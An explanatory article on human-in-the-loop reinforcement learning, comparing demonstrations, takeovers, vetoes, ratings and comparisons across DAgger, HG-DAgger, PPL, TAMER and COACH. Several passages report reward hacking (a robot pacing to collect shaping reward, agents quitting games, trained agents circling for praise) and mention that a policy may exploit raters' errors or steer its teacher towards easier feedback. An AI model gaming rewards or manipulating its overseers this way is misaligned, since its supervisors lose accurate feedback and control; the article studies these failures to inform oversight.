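# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for overseeing deployed AI systems: how the methods compare and where each applies

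## What a person can give a learning system

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training and supervising machines that learn by trial and error, in which people supply part of what the machine learns from. A person might drive a simulated car while software records the steering, pick the better of two answers from a chatbot, or stop a software agent before it deletes a file. Researchers developed these methods on driving simulators, video games and small robots. Companies now use them on language assistants, coding agents and fleets of working robots. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff et al., 2024) treats all reinforcement learning as human-in-the-loop, even where the finished system works alone, since someone had to decide what the system should aim at.

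The kinds of input a person can give differ greatly in the skill and attention they require and in what a learning algorithm can learn from them. Once a capable system is in use, these differences largely determine how much control its supervisors have.

### A parcel robot

A robot might carry parcels from a mailroom to an office. At each step it is in some *state* (where it stands, whether it holds the parcel) and takes an *action* (forward, left, right, wait), which leads to the next state. It chooses each action using a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network. After each action it receives a number called the *reward*. The designer might subtract 1 point for each step and add 10 points on arrival.

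Two routes lead to the office: three steps by a back corridor, five through the lobby. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, so the corridor is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the lobby 10 − 5 = 5. Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 5.39 and the lobby 2.47, so the corridor still ranks higher. The sums below use γ = 1. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return. The robot tries actions and collects rewards without being told which action is right in a given state, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward.

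Anything the designer leaves out of the reward has no effect on this search. A real parcel robot should also avoid startling visitors, blocking fire doors and rolling into meetings, and it is far from obvious how many extra steps it should take to avoid startling one visitor. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as their example of a task where it is hard to specify exactly how to weigh the different aims.

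An untrained robot that moves at random will seldom reach the office, so it seldom collects the 10 points it is supposed to learn from. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose ours adds 3 points for each step towards the office. A straight run down the corridor now earns 16 points. But a robot that steps forward and back again earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point per round trip, and it can repeat this forever. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designer meant it to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases, including agents that gathered intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Designers can fix the pacing by also subtracting 3 points for each step away from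 the office, but someone has to notice it first.

### From doing the task to using the product

Instead of perfecting the numbers, engineers can turn to people. What they can ask for runs, roughly, from the most demanding to the least.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, such as an operator steering the robot to the office with a joystick. The operator has to be able to do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that good demonstrations are not always available, that it is hard for a learner to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. For example, someone who drives fast may want a self-driving car to drive cautiously.

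In a *takeover*, the operator takes control while the robot is acting and supplies the actions until she hands control back. She needs the same skill as a demonstrator and must also watch the robot, but she only supplies actions for the stretches that go badly. Engineers can learn from both her actions and her decision to intervene, which is evidence against whatever the robot was doing just before. They cannot know how the run would have ended without her, whereas a person who corrects a finished run leaves them with both the original and the corrected version.

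A *veto* requires less of the person. When the guard sees the robot turn towards the lobby, he can press a button to stop it without knowing a better route, as long as he recognises the bad action in time. The button press marks that one action as bad but doesn't show which alternative would be better. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore think emergency stops provide too little information to teach a task alone and regard them as a supplement to other feedback.

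Raters need no control skill, since they only watch. A *rating* is an absolute judgement of one behaviour or output, such as a score or a thumbs-up. Ratings are hard to keep consistent because nothing on the screen anchors the scale, so a run that earns 6 out of 10 on Monday may not earn 6 on Friday. A *comparison*, or preference, is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better, so each option gives the rater a reference point for the other. People generally find this easier than scoring. However, each answer carries little information, and a learner trained on these labels can credit the wrong feature, such as lighting that happened to be brighter in the clips raters preferred. The two runs must also be similar enough to compare, unlike, say, delivering a letter at night and delivering a crate at noon.

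An *outcome label* records whether a finished attempt succeeded. For the robot, this is trivial to judge by checking whether the parcel is on the desk. But if a run of 200 steps fails, the label doesn't show which step was at fault. The ranking by effort also does not hold here for some tasks, because checking whether a long computer program works can take far more work than saying which of two programs reads better.

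The last kind of input is *user signals*, meaning anything a product records about its users' reactions and turns into reward. A thumbs-up inside a product is a rating, and it is also a user signal once the company trains on it. User signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. An office worker who stops booking the robot gives one without being asked, but she may have stopped because the robot was late or because she changed desks.

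Researchers have relied heavily on comparisons, the main form of feedback in language-model training. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, including whether people give it deliberately. They argue that comparisons are only a very limited way for a person to express what she wants.

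### Copying the action, inferring the goal

An engineer can use joystick recordings of a robot's operator in two ways. The simpler is to train a network to copy the operator. For each recorded state, the network learns to produce the action the operator took, without using a reward. Problems arise when the robot drifts into a state the operator never visited, because the recordings don't show what to do there. DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm, addresses this by having the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches.

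Ratings and comparisons contain no action to copy, so engineers usually use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good people would judge a behaviour to be. Engineers then use the model's output as the reward. Training a policy on a reward learned from human judgements, usually comparisons, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Demonstrations can also be used to recover a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A goal is useful to recover because, unlike a list of turns, it still applies in a new building. The key difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

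The parcel robot shows how. The operator takes the corridor every time. Here are three rewards she might have in mind, with the return of each route, and of the corridor once building repairs have stretched it to seven steps:

| Candidate reward | Corridor, 3 steps | Lobby, 5 steps | Corridor during repairs, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, +10 on delivery | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, and −4 for entering the lobby | 7 | 1 | 3 |
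| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards fit what she did. Under the first, she cares about speed, and the corridor is quicker. Under the second, she also wants to spare the visitors. Under the third, every route is equally good, including the corridor. A thousand more recordings would not distinguish the three rewards. Once the repairs begin, a robot trained on the first reward goes through the lobby (5 versus 3 for the corridor), while one trained on the second stays in the corridor (3 versus 1 for the lobby).

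Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's exact condition. If the reward R depends only on the state, an observed policy π is optimal precisely when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

$P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the operator's choices, and $P_a$ holds those under the alternative action a. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the expected return from each state if she keeps acting as before. The formula therefore requires that her action lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any alternative leads to. Each row is a linear inequality in R, and the rewards that satisfy every row form a region that always includes R = 0.

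Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes only the units. The ambiguity about the lobby is different, because it would disappear if the building made the operator choose between saving steps and sparing visitors. Ng and Russell proposed choosing from the region by rule of thumb, preferring a reward that makes the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by a wide margin and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, adding a penalty that pushes most of the reward's entries to zero. In the parcel example these two preferences conflict, since the wide margin favours the reward with the lobby charge (7 against 1) and the penalty favours the one without. The choice would then depend on how heavily the engineer weights the penalty rather than on what the operator wants.

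Amin and Singh propose inferring a person's reward from how the person behaves in several environments. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes with a largest reward of 10, their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 somewhere on the grid. If the experimenter can change the environment freely, the number of environments needed to determine the reward (apart from its units) grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Few experimenters have that freedom outside a simulation, and the proof assumes that the person always behaves optimally.

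A well-chosen comparison can also distinguish between some rewards. An engineer can show the operator a five-step run through the lobby beside a seven-step run in which the robot dawdles in the corridor. Her answer separates the first two rewards in the table, even though nobody would ever demonstrate the dawdling run. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds that neither demonstrations nor comparisons determine the reward uniquely, even with infinite data. Whether this matters depends on what the engineer wants to compute from the reward. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce and g(R) be the result the engineer wants, such as a best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. The lobby ambiguity meets this condition in a building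 that never changes, but deployed systems often encounter changed buildings.

All this assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If the operator takes the lobby by mistake, a method that assumes perfect behaviour has to find a reward under which the lobby was the right choice. Researchers therefore often model people as noisy choosers, who pick better options more often than worse ones. This allows for mistakes, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that rewards that lead to the same noisy behaviour still cannot be told apart.

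### Before release, in action, in retraining

People can enter the loop before release, while the system acts, and during retraining. Before release, staff or hired raters demonstrate behavior and score or compare the system's outputs. While the system acts, a supervisor can take over or veto an action. In retraining, engineers collect records of use, including takeovers, vetoes and user signals, and train a new version on them. Retzlaff and colleagues divide the work into four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. For oversight it helps to split deployment into live supervision and retraining, because they protect against different things. A guard with a stop button can keep a robot out of the lobby today, but he will have to press the button again tomorrow if nobody trains the system on his vetoes. An engineer who retrains it on last month's logs is too late to help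 a visitor the robot startled, but can change every later run.

A system still needs human input after release, however much work was done beforehand. Metz and colleagues describe a household robot that arrives with general training but must still learn where its new owners keep their things and which of its habits annoy them.

Some algorithms can reuse old logs for retraining. Others, such as the widely used PPO, learn only from *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the current version of the policy, so a company that uses one has to collect new reactions for each new version.

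### Five questions for any arrangement

The cases differ too much in hardware and subject matter for a direct ranking. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What must the person be able to do? Steering a robot, spotting a bad turn and seeing that a parcel has arrived are separate abilities, and a system may outgrow its supervisors in one of them long before the others.

2. How fast? A takeover has to come before the collision. A comparison of two recordings can wait until next week.

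3. How often? The guard must watch every run he is to protect, while a rater sees a sample. An arrangement that one guard can manage with a single robot may be hopeless with a thousand.

4. What does the learner do with the answer? It may copy an action, fit a reward, or, where a veto goes into no training set, do nothing with it.

5. What happens when the person is wrong? A mistaken veto costs one delivery. A mistaken demonstration teaches a bad action in the states it covers. A mistaken comparison enters the reward model and, through it, affects runs that nobody ever judged. Random slips tend to wash out over many answers, but shared habits of judgement do not: if raters all like a robot that looks busy, training will turn out robots that look busy. Kaufmann and colleagues report an open dispute about how far this goes, with some researchers warning that a policy may learn to exploit errors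 in human judgement, or even to steer its teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

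## Demonstrations and takeovers in learning to drive

### A van that copied its driver

Driving suits learning from demonstration because most adults can do it and a car can record what they do. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van around 1990. A person drove the van along a road for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. For each camera image, shrunk to 30 × 32 pixels, the network learned to output the direction the person was steering. It could then steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road that were new to it.

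Researchers call this kind of copying *behaviour cloning*. Pomerleau noticed that because a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, the recordings contain no view from the verge and no example of steering back.

He used software to generate the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, which showed the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to the side or 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then calculated the turn that would bring the van back to the driver's line. Geometry alone determines the right turn on an empty road, but someone has to demonstrate what a careful driver would do after coming too close to a cyclist.

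Demonstrations also don't show what the driver was responding to. ALVINN steered well along a dirt road with a ditch on the right, but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left.

### Why small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the recovery problem. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy π, and let ε be the rate at which the clone's actions differ from the expert's in states the expert visits.

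Until its first mistake, the clone is in the kind of state it learned from. After that it may be anywhere, and in the worst case every remaining step costs the full 1. A first mistake at step t therefore costs at most T − t + 1. If the chance of a mistake is the same ε at each step, the expected extra cost is at most

$$\epsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Mistakes can also bunch at the start. A clone that always gets the first step wrong and would get every other step right has an average error of only 1/T, yet it can lose the whole run. The general bound has to cover this case too:

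$$J(\pi_{\text{clone}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100, which is the largest possible loss over a run of 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. A bound that grew as Tε would give 1. Doubling T quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second. Many real mistakes are harmless, and clones often do much better than the bound, but Ross and colleagues point out that on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

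### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is their way to get close to Tε. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives. Engineers record the states and her actions and train a first policy on them.
2. The policy drives. Optionally, the expert's action goes to the wheels some fraction β of the time, and β shrinks from round to round.
3. For every state the car visits, the expert supplies the action she would have taken there.
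4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that scores best on validation data.

If the policy drifts to the verge in one round, the next round's data contain views from the verge with the right steering attached. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi_{\text{DAgger}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

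where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert drives from then on. When she can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. When she can't, because the car is already over the edge, u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. The error rate has changed as well: $\epsilon_N$ measures mistakes in the states that the learner reaches, which may be harder than the expert's. The comparison of 100 with 1 therefore assumes quick recovery and an equal error rate, and is somewhat kind to DAgger.

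Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track where a kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

### Letting the driver decide when to take over

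Step 3 requires a human driver to turn a wheel that isn't steering the car. Drivers depend on feeling how the car responds, so if she turns left and the car keeps going right, she can't tell whether her turn was too sharp or too late. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that mixing in her actions with probability β creates another problem, because control then switches back and forth between her and the policy, which feels to her like a lag in the steering. People respond to lag by overcorrecting, and the overcorrections enter the training data as correct actions. Collecting data this way is also risky, because a half-trained network is driving a real car.

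Their human-gated version of DAgger replaces this labelling with takeovers. When the driver decides the car has entered an unsafe state, she takes sole control and steers it back to safety. Only the stretches she drives enter the training set. They record recoveries from the system's own mistakes, which ALVINN's driver could not supply, and she produces them while driving normally.

In the experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road without leaving it. The obstacles stood about 30 metres apart in randomly chosen lanes. All methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions, and then went through five rounds that each added about 2,000 more. The road tests used a real car and simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car, and the expert, who could see the obstacles, controlled it with a second steering wheel and set of pedals.

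On five fixed obstacle layouts, the cloned policy hit one obstacle and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and one departure, and the human-gated policy had neither. The collision rates reported by Kelly and colleagues imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, and the two versions of DAgger differed by only two events. The researchers say that the amount of data limits the statistical significance of the results. The simulations are somewhat stronger evidence for the human-gated version, which learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, as β fell and the policy was in control more of the time. The researchers suspect that lag had spoiled the expert's labels, but they did not test this directly.

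Takeovers also proved useful for measuring risk. The policy was an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, and Kelly and colleagues used disagreement among them to measure the policy's doubt. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, runs that began in states with doubt above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that began below it. The researchers propose as future work that a deployed car could use such a threshold to hand control to a more cautious controller.

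### One takeover, several comparisons

Human-gated DAgger learns only from the states in which the driver was steering. If the driver brakes early, as a good supervisor should, the car never enters the dangerous states ahead, so the data don't include them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap by forecasting those states.

The PPL method takes the policy's proposed action and calculates where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating that action. The screen shows this path as a row of dots, and the person takes over if the path looks dangerous. At each step the person controls, the software records their action and the one the policy would have taken. It also forecasts the next L states along the policy's path. For the current state and each forecast state, it stores a comparison that ranks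 the person's action above the policy's. With L = 4, each step of human driving yields five comparisons, four of which are for forecast states that the car never reached.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is ordinary behaviour cloning on her actions. The other works on the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a_{\text{policy}} \mid \tilde{s})\bigr)$$

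Here $\tilde{s}$ is a current or forecast state, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant (0.1 in the experiments, and unrelated to DAgger's β). The loss falls as the policy makes her action more likely relative to the one she overrode. The comparisons change the policy directly, without a reward model.

The method's weak point is its assumption that an action that is right now will still be right a few steps later. The human chose a slight left turn for the present state, but half a second further along the policy's path, that turn might be too little. The performance gap between the human and the policy is bounded by a term of order $\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$, where ε now measures how far training falls short of the best fit to the comparisons. A larger L reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, the mismatch between the states in the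 comparisons and those the policy visits, but increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, the error in the comparisons. In the driving task, success rose up to L = 4 and then declined.

Cai and colleagues tested PPL with real people in heavy traffic in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The five participants were students with driving licences and video-gaming experience, who first practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. Every method in the table below except plain cloning trained for 10,000 steps, with a person taking over for some of those steps. Thrifty-DAgger requests help when its own measures indicate likely trouble. IWR is a form of imitation that gives takeovers extra weight, and PVP learns a value function that discourages behaviour likely to lead to a takeover.

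| Method | Steps the person controlled | Success rate in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| The person driving | all | 95% |

PPL used 41% fewer human steps than PVP but only 9% fewer than Thrifty-DAgger, so its advantage over Thrifty-DAgger is almost entirely in how well the car drove. The baselines do not include human-gated DAgger. The closest substitute is a test in which a trained network took the person's place and the policy copied the takeovers without using the comparisons. That policy reached 42%, compared with 81% for full PPL. Using the comparisons without copying the takeovers reached only 4%, so the method needs both.

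A trained network also supervised two simulated robot-arm tasks. PPL needed far fewer expert steps than PVP for wiping a table (200 against 2,300), but about as many for fitting a metal ring over a peg (48,000 against 49,000). PPL succeeded more often on the ring task (51% against 35%).

These figures count the steps that the person controlled. In the driving experiment she also had to watch the other 7,100.

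### When the driver is late, or wrong

A takeover is only worth learning from if the person can do the task, is watching, and reacts in time to prevent damage. Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that their method is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly spot and react to danger. A car at 20 miles per hour travels about nine metres if the person hesitates for one second. Cai and colleagues make the supervisor's job easier by showing her a prediction of the next second, but they still assume that she always knows the best correction and performs it accurately.

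*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) suggests that people often intervene late. It gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes the controls just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees at the last moment but doesn't learn to stay on the path. Delays arose unprompted while Zhu, Meger and Dudek were collecting data on simulated roads. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, and sometimes he saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. In some runs he took over too late to prevent the crash. They also expect delays to grow as a policy improves, because people come to trust it. This would be a drawback when supervising capable systems, because they would rarely fail but people would be slowest to respond when they did.

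Late corrections are common outside driving too. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that many corrections of a robot's motion came very late and revealed less about what the person wanted, since much of the task was already over. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The participants stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, rather than in response to single bad actions. Waiting like this is sensible when an arm is stuck but dangerous when a car is moving. Their corrections were also worse than demonstrations, and the fully trained policy's own actions scored higher than the participants' actions in the same states. Copying every takeover would make a policy at that level worse. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers as hints about what to try in reinforcement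 learning, and *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, likewise treats them as a mixture of good and bad.

One way to correct for late takeovers is to ask the supervisor how late she was, which can be done even after all the data are collected. Zhu and colleagues express this as a tolerance, the amount of accumulated error she let pass before acting. For example, if she took over during one stretch of driving at a tolerance of 5 and let another pass at a tolerance of 3, the first stretch's errors added up to more than 5 and the second's to at most 3, so the first was worse. From many such comparisons, the method learns how bad each action is and trains the policy to avoid bad actions everywhere, including in the early drift that nobody corrected. Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes in simulation with no loss of performance. The method relies on supervisors being able to judge roughly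 how distracted they were.

A car maker with ordinary customers can hardly ask them about every takeover. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used only logs of 11,162 takeovers in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after. Their software creates candidate paths by shifting the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps, and adds the car's own plans with small variations. A second network scores the candidates. It learns to give high scores to paths close to normal driving and to the driving that followed takeovers, and low scores to the path the car took in the six seconds before a takeover. A candidate that scores clearly higher than that path becomes the new training target. If the driver took over for no good reason, the car's original plan can score highest.

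The share of successful runs rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, which cut failures by about 37%. Copying the takeovers as recorded raised the share to 75.30%, which cut failures by about 15%. Ren and colleagues ran the tests in scenes they had reconstructed from real recordings, so the results don't show how the updated cars would behave on the road. Moving a correction earlier can also create a path that no one should drive. Some of the shifted paths left the drivable area, and the scoring network has to catch such paths.

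The number of takeovers can also mislead supervisors who use it to measure a deployed fleet's safety. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase, and that takeovers can hide a policy's failures unless the logs record who was in control. If drivers relax as they come to trust a car, they will take over less often even if the car has not improved.

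## Live reward and punishment from a human trainer

### Two keys and a game of Tetris

Judging someone else's driving takes less skill than taking over the car. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) tested whether judgement alone is enough to teach a task. In their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a person watches a learning program, called the agent, play Tetris and presses one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The agent never receives the game's score.

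It learns a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. At each time step, the software does the following:

1. It adds up the key presses since the previous step.
2. If there were any, it compares the total with the model's prediction for the last action and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If there were none, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.
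3. It predicts the signal for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the next signal, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences, so if a piece leaves a gap that will cause trouble ten moves later, she can punish the move at once. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted signal, and this turned out to give enough variety because when the trainer keeps punishing a move, its prediction falls below that of another move, which the agent then tries.

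The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. Trainers could not do this in Knox and Stone's other task, Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer pressed a key, the action she was judging was several steps old.

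TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent steps, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that reactions take between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a step has just ended when the key press arrives, the credit works out as follows:

| When the step took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s range | Share of the signal |
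|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30–0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45–0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The software divides credit for the trainer's signal among several steps. It compares the signal with the average of the model's predictions for those steps, weighted by each step's share of the credit, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Some credit always goes to the wrong step, but over many signals the right actions should receive more of it.

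Nine people trained Tetris agents, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) gives the instructions they heard, which allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's own score:

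| Method | Lines cleared per game by game 3 | Best average | Games needed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR, which learns the value of moves | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Human signals helped the agent learn very quickly at first but limited how well it eventually played. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent's play. The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the human-trained agent. In Mountain Car, where 19 people trained agents, TAMER outperformed a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts and did about as well afterwards.

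### Circling for praise

People give praise differently from how a designer sets rewards, so feeding their key presses to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards is less simple than it might seem. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each step, the participants chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

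Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for a good step and −0.5 for a bad one, and the walk to the door takes six good steps. A dog could also follow the path for three steps (+1.5), cut back through the garden for two (−1) and step back onto the path where it started (+0.5). Each lap earns 1 point. Walking to the door earns 3 points and ends the episode, so a dog that keeps circling has earned more after four laps.

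Discounting changes the totals:

| Discount factor γ | Walking to the door | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 3 | no limit |

An agent that maximises the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 should never go inside. The parcel robot had the same fault when it stepped back and forth to collect shaping rewards, but here nobody wrote the faulty reward down. TAMER avoids this loop because, at the point where the dog would leave the path, the predicted signal is 0.5 for staying on it and −0.5 for entering the garden.

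In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, 36 of the 39 trainers produced such loops, giving net praise for a six-step circuit through the garden, with an average total of +1.20. About 17 of them also rewarded the dog for any step along the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Making the agent look only one step ahead doesn't fix that, because equal praise in both directions gives it no reason to head for the door.

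In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call these loops "positive circuits" and measure how they harm performance. They used models of 19 Mountain Car trainers' signals, each as the reward for a conventional learner. With γ = 1, all 19 produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. All five agents they observed at γ = 1 were following such loops.

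Those trainers had been teaching agents that considered only the next signal, and they might have behaved differently with another kind of learner. Knox and Stone therefore had people train a simulated robot live in a small maze, with γ set anywhere from 0 to 1. Success again fell as γ rose. One trainer at γ = 0.9 complained that the reward key produced "not much response in the robot". Trainers tried to adapt, and at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than praise, but most of the agents still failed.

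An agent that ignores future rewards has to be micromanaged, because it learns which steps the trainer likes but not where they should lead. Knox and Stone found a partial remedy. When the robot reached the goal, they moved it back to the start and kept counting rewards, so reaching the goal no longer ended them. Agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 then learned well and could learn where the goal was. However, the maze had only 30 positions, and the software recalculated the value of every one about 40 times per step. When it concentrated on positions near the robot, as learners in large tasks usually must, performance dropped again.

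### Better than usual, worse than usual

TAMER assumes that a trainer's signal for a given action stays the same over time. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested it with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two walks, one group of participants saw the dog cross the green squares ("bad"), another saw it take a safe detour ("alright") and a third saw it take the best route ("good"). On the third walk, all three groups saw it take the detour.

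The first step of that detour was identical in all three groups, but the average response to it, on a scale from −50 to 50, was +9.8 after bad walks, −18.3 after alright ones and −10.8 after good ones. People praised the detour when it improved on the earlier walks and punished it when they had come to expect better.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such signals are close to what reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage*:

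$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Q is the return expected if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy π, and V is the return expected if it follows π from the start. The advantage, Q − V, is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If crossing the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the best route 3, the detour has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 for a dog that always crosses the green squares. Once the dog has learned the best route, the same detour has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1.

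Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly and does without a model of the trainer. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α for the learning rate and f for the trainer's signal, the update after each action is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise raises the action's probability and punishment lowers it. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent receiving more signals for actions it takes more often. If trainers' signals equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves.

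People's feedback only partly matches the advantage reading. An action the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished the "alright" dogs for repeating their usual detour. In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. Their praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, as the advantage reading predicts, but stayed above zero even when the dog was already walking perfectly. Participants followed the dog's progress closely, and their estimates of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true level. That matters for COACH, because a trainer has to know how the agent usually behaves to judge whether an action is better than usual.

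MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the software applied each signal to the action from six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. An ordinary press affected roughly the last second or two of behaviour. For a special press worth +4, the weight decreased so slowly that the press reinforced the whole preceding minute. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

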